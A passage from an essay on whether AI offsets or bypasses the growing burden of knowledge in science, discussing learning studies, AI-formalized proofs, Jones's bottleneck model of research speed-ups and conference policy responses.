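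A 500-fold increase over 115 years is about 5.5 percent a year, the rate at which Jones found the literature growing in the 2000s. If newcomers must read even a small part of the additional papers, AI could make the burden heavier. A gap between papers and progress could mean that more papers do harm, but it could also mean that discoveries have become harder and that scientists have had to do more work to keep up.

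Recent evidence supports part of the argument. Castellacci and colleagues cite an analysis of 2.1 million preprints, which found that researchers who adopted language models increased their output by 24 to 89 percent, depending on their field and background. It also found that many of the new manuscripts used more complex language but had weaker content. An audit of 2.5 million medical papers found one invented reference for every 277 papers in early 2026, compared with one for every 2,828 in 2023. Readers once used fluent writing as a rough sign of competent work, but now they have to check more of the work themselves.

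Kapoor and Narayanan's argument is weaker where a computer can check the results. They wrote before AI began to solve famous open problems in mathematics, and a correct solution to one of these is progress as well as output. Their argument fits fields where nobody can quickly tell a good paper from a bad one.

### Learning with AI

If AI lets people learn faster, students with access to it should know more after the same amount of study. Castellacci and colleagues describe two experiments by Lehmann and others in which people learned to program with or without a language model. On average, those with the model and those without it learned equally well. But students who asked the model for solutions covered more material and understood less of it, while those who asked for explanations understood more.

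The students who asked AI for solutions could produce more, but they did not gain expertise. Asking for explanations looks more like a way to reduce the effort of learning. The difference may partly reflect the students themselves, though, because people who already learn well may be more inclined to ask why an answer works.

The participants in these experiments were still learning to program, so the results do not show how quickly AI could bring a trained biologist to the frontier of chemistry. A better test would ask scientists to reproduce a recent result from a field they had never studied, half of them with AI and half without. The researchers could then take the AI away and ask everyone to find the mistake in a similar result. The scientists who had AI might finish the first task sooner but do no better on the second.

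AI could also weaken scientists' training. Doctoral students learn by writing drafts, fixing programs and puzzling over odd data, and AI can now do much of this for them. Castellacci's group calls the danger "capacity depletion". Hao and colleagues found that papers using AI had an average of 1.99 junior authors, compared with 2.89 for other papers. That is 31 percent fewer, while the number of established authors was only 11 percent lower. If laboratories no longer need beginners for routine work, fewer people may learn enough to supervise the AI.

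People raised similar worries about calculators and statistical software, and neither ended mathematical reasoning. Castellacci and colleagues reply that a calculator replaces a narrow procedure, whereas AI can take over writing, reading the literature and analyzing data, which make up most of a doctorate. They also cite a small brain-imaging study in which people who wrote essays with a language model remembered less of what they had written. That study has appeared only as a preliminary paper, and other researchers dispute what it means.

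Whether this loss matters depends on how long research will need human experts. If AI will soon do a task reliably without supervision, students can skip learning it, just as most scientists use microscopes without learning the optics. If AI still makes mistakes that only an expert can catch, skipping the task saves time now but leaves nobody to catch those mistakes later. Students can't easily tell which case applies, because a doctorate takes years and AI changes within months.

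### AI as the researcher

Mathematicians spent decades proving the classification of finite simple groups, a complete list of the basic building blocks of symmetry. The proof runs to about 15,000 pages across more than 500 articles by around 100 people. Reading it at ten pages a day would take more than four years, even for someone who understood every step immediately. It is too long for any newcomer to master and then extend within an ordinary training period.

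In October 2026 the company Axiom Math released a fully computer-checked version of the proof of the classification of finite simple groups. According to Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026), its engineers and mathematicians directed dozens of AI agents, which took 24 days to rewrite the proof in Lean, a language for proofs that computers can check. *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, by Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, lists 715 papers and books in the project. The work exposed 34 notable problems in the published record, and the team resolved them all. It also produced a new result in group theory.

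This was fast even by the standards of that summer. Han (2026), in *AI写下近百万行代码* ("AI writes nearly a million lines of code"), reports that 15 people took six years to put one part of the classification, the Feit–Thompson theorem, into a form a computer could check. A team based mainly at Tsinghua University used AI and did the same for that theorem and three others in about seven months. When Han's article appeared in early September, a member of the team said that formalizing the full classification was still far off, but Axiom finished it less than eight weeks later.

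Nobody had to train for years to do this work, although people had already discovered the proof and experts directed the agents. The result also doesn't reduce how much human readers have to learn. The Lean version has 43.1 million lines, which would fill 862,000 pages at 50 lines a page, more than 50 times the length of the original. Mathematicians can now rely on the theorem with more confidence, but anyone who wants to know why it is true still has to learn the argument from people or from a better explanation.

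AI has also produced proofs that people had not found. On November 23, 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP, a problem open since the late 1970s, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson describes in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026). The problem concerns two similar quantities calculated from a square table of numbers, the determinant and the permanent. People can calculate the determinant with a manageable number of additions and multiplications, but the proofs show that for the permanent this number must grow faster than any polynomial as the table gets larger. Both proofs have versions that the proof software Lean can check.

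These results show that a discovery at the frontier no longer requires a person who has trained to reach it, but not that the burden of knowledge had kept people from making this particular discovery. AI may have succeeded because it could combine distant parts of mathematics, or because it could try far more approaches within a single part. If it mostly tried more approaches, it solved a hard problem that a larger number of ordinary specialists might have solved the same way.

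In *A golden age of science is coming*, Noah Smith (2026) makes the broadest case that AI ends the constraint. He argues that human scientists take decades to train and often reach the frontier too old to have new ideas, whereas AI can absorb a whole literature very quickly. AI can also find the frontier for human scientists. Because companies can run more AI researchers by building more data centers, the number of researchers no longer depends on how many talented people there are.

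The copying argument is strong, and it does not require AI to be smarter than the best scientists. A million competent researchers who never needed individual training would be a large addition to science. But Smith's evidence for faster progress outside mathematics is preliminary. He cites several AI-assisted drug development projects, but most of their results have not yet reached human trials. He says it is far too early to know how much AI will raise productivity growth, and he thinks AI may eventually run into diminishing returns.

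### Tasks that AI does not speed up

Jones is cautious mainly because research consists of many tasks, and slow ones hold back the rest. He illustrates this with two tasks, each with a productivity of 1. If one becomes infinitely productive, their ordinary average becomes infinite, but progress only doubles if it depends on their harmonic average, which gives more weight to the less productive task. Even if an AI could design an experiment instantly, researchers would still have to wait for the cells to grow.

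His 2025 paper lets laboratories move money toward whatever is holding them up. If s is the share of the research budget that goes to tasks AI cannot do, then infinitely productive AI speeds up research by at most

1/s²

times. The share counts twice because the perfected tasks no longer cause delay, and because the money once spent on them can go to the others. Jones starts from a budget with two-thirds for people and one-third for machines and other costs. The table assumes that everything in the machine share becomes perfect, along with whatever tasks AI takes over from people.

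| Share of human tasks that AI takes over | Largest possible speed-up |
|---|---|
| None | 2.25 times |
| 25% | 4 times |
| 50% | 9 times |
| 90% | 225 times |

The last figure falls sharply if some of the machines are equipment that AI cannot improve, such as telescopes or centrifuges. If such equipment accounts for half of the machine share, automating 90 percent of human tasks speeds up research by only about 18 times. These gains are also immediate, and growth will slow again afterwards if each advance makes the next one harder.

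Jones bases the harmonic average on his work with Mohammad Ahmadpoor. They estimated how team members' abilities combine in hundreds of scientific and technical fields, and the typical field came close to a harmonic average. But two scientists who coauthor a paper may depend on each other differently from a scientist and a machine, so the estimate may not apply to AI.

AI looks more powerful in *AI in Science* (Agrawal, McHale and Oettl, 2025) than in Jones's model, because the paper multiplies four kinds of productivity: choosing questions, generating ideas, designing solutions and testing them. If AI makes design ten times as productive, research as a whole also becomes ten times as productive. In Jones's model, with four equally costly tasks, the same improvement speeds up research by only about 1.5 times. Multiplication makes sense if AI raises the chance that a design will work, because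 fewer tests then fail, but Jones's average makes more sense if AI only saves people time on design.

The difference between fields is less controversial. Jones expects very large gains from superintelligent AI in pure mathematics and software, where nearly all the work is thinking, and much smaller ones in drug development and particle physics. Oettl (2026), in *AI, Innovation, and Economic Growth*, points out that AI can test software thousands of times without the physical work needed to test a drug or a chip. The proofs of 2026 fit this pattern, since Lean could check every step immediately.

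AI research is a harder case because it mostly takes place on computers. In October 2026 Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). AI wrote most of the company's production code, but about 88 percent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. DeepMind's index of its models' abilities had risen at a steady rate, and the company credited its newest model's unusually good score to more computing power and investment.

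Bottlenecks could explain this, but it is also possible that progress would otherwise have slowed, because there was more to learn or because the easy improvements were gone, and that AI helped just enough to keep it steady. DeepMind's account also changed within weeks. In late November Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior executive there, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in DeepMind's recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

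Jones's limits also apply only while the list of tasks that AI cannot do stays the same. Robots might shorten that list by taking over some laboratory work, and the table shows that the possible speed-up rises steeply as the list gets shorter. Bazzichi and colleagues cite a 2026 model by Davidson and others in which growth can accelerate without limit despite bottlenecks, if automation spreads quickly enough.

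### What is left for people to understand

People still chose the problems in the most famous cases. Researchers posed VP ≠ VNP in the 1970s and spent decades working out why it mattered. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl expect human judgment to remain important for at least some of this work, particularly where there is little data to learn from. Their reasons are based on AI as it was in 2025, and the theory of the burden doesn't rule out AI choosing good questions too. But someone must still decide which questions are worth paying for, and that depends on what people want as well as on what is known.

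Lean also cannot check whether a theorem means what its readers think it means. It checks that a proof follows from its definitions, so if a definition is slightly wrong, a valid proof can establish something other than the intended result. Checking the definitions takes far less work than checking the whole proof, but it requires someone who knows the subject.

Theoretical computer scientists have already had to decide how much understanding to require of authors. The program committee of STOC, one of their leading conferences, says in *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026) that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. Authors and reviewers may still use AI, but each submission for 2027 needs a video in which an author explains the work. Nobody may submit more than five papers, and submissions are public and carry their authors'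 names. The conference's public list had 1,665 submissions in November 2026, compared with about 800 for the two previous editions.

The video requirement restores some of the burden at a later stage, because researchers who no longer have to learn the field to find a proof may still have to learn it to explain one. This should usually take less time, since the author can study only the argument that worked. But AI can produce new proofs faster than people can learn them. A good video also shows only that one author can explain the paper, which takes less understanding than discovering the next result.

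AI can offset the burden of knowledge for human researchers or bypass them. It offsets the burden if it helps a chemist learn biology in two years instead of five, or work well with biological ideas that she can check. It bypasses her if it makes the discovery itself and she only receives the result. Both could lead to the same new drug, but she becomes more capable only when AI offsets the burden.

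Bypassing people could even increase the burden on those who still want to do research themselves. In the earlier example, the number of AI researchers grows by 10 percent a year and productivity by 8 percent. If knowledge deepens with productivity as it does in the worked example (a δ of 1.5), its depth doubles about every six years. For people who kept training as the model predicts, the share of the field each one covers would halve roughly every nine years, compared with every 130 years before. AI tutors and clearer explanations could slow this, but they would have to improve extremely fast to stop it.

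Christopher Kempes and David Krakauer think people should keep learning anyway. In Nautilus' *Science After Super Intelligence* (2026), they compare a superintelligent AI to an alien species that arrives with knowledge people might need generations to learn. They argue that science aims at understanding as well as useful results, and that chess has become more popular since computers surpassed the best players. Grandmasters now train with chess programs and play better as a result. Scientists could study AI's discoveries in the same way, but someone would have to pay them. Governments mostly fund science for its useful results, which AI might supply without scientists.
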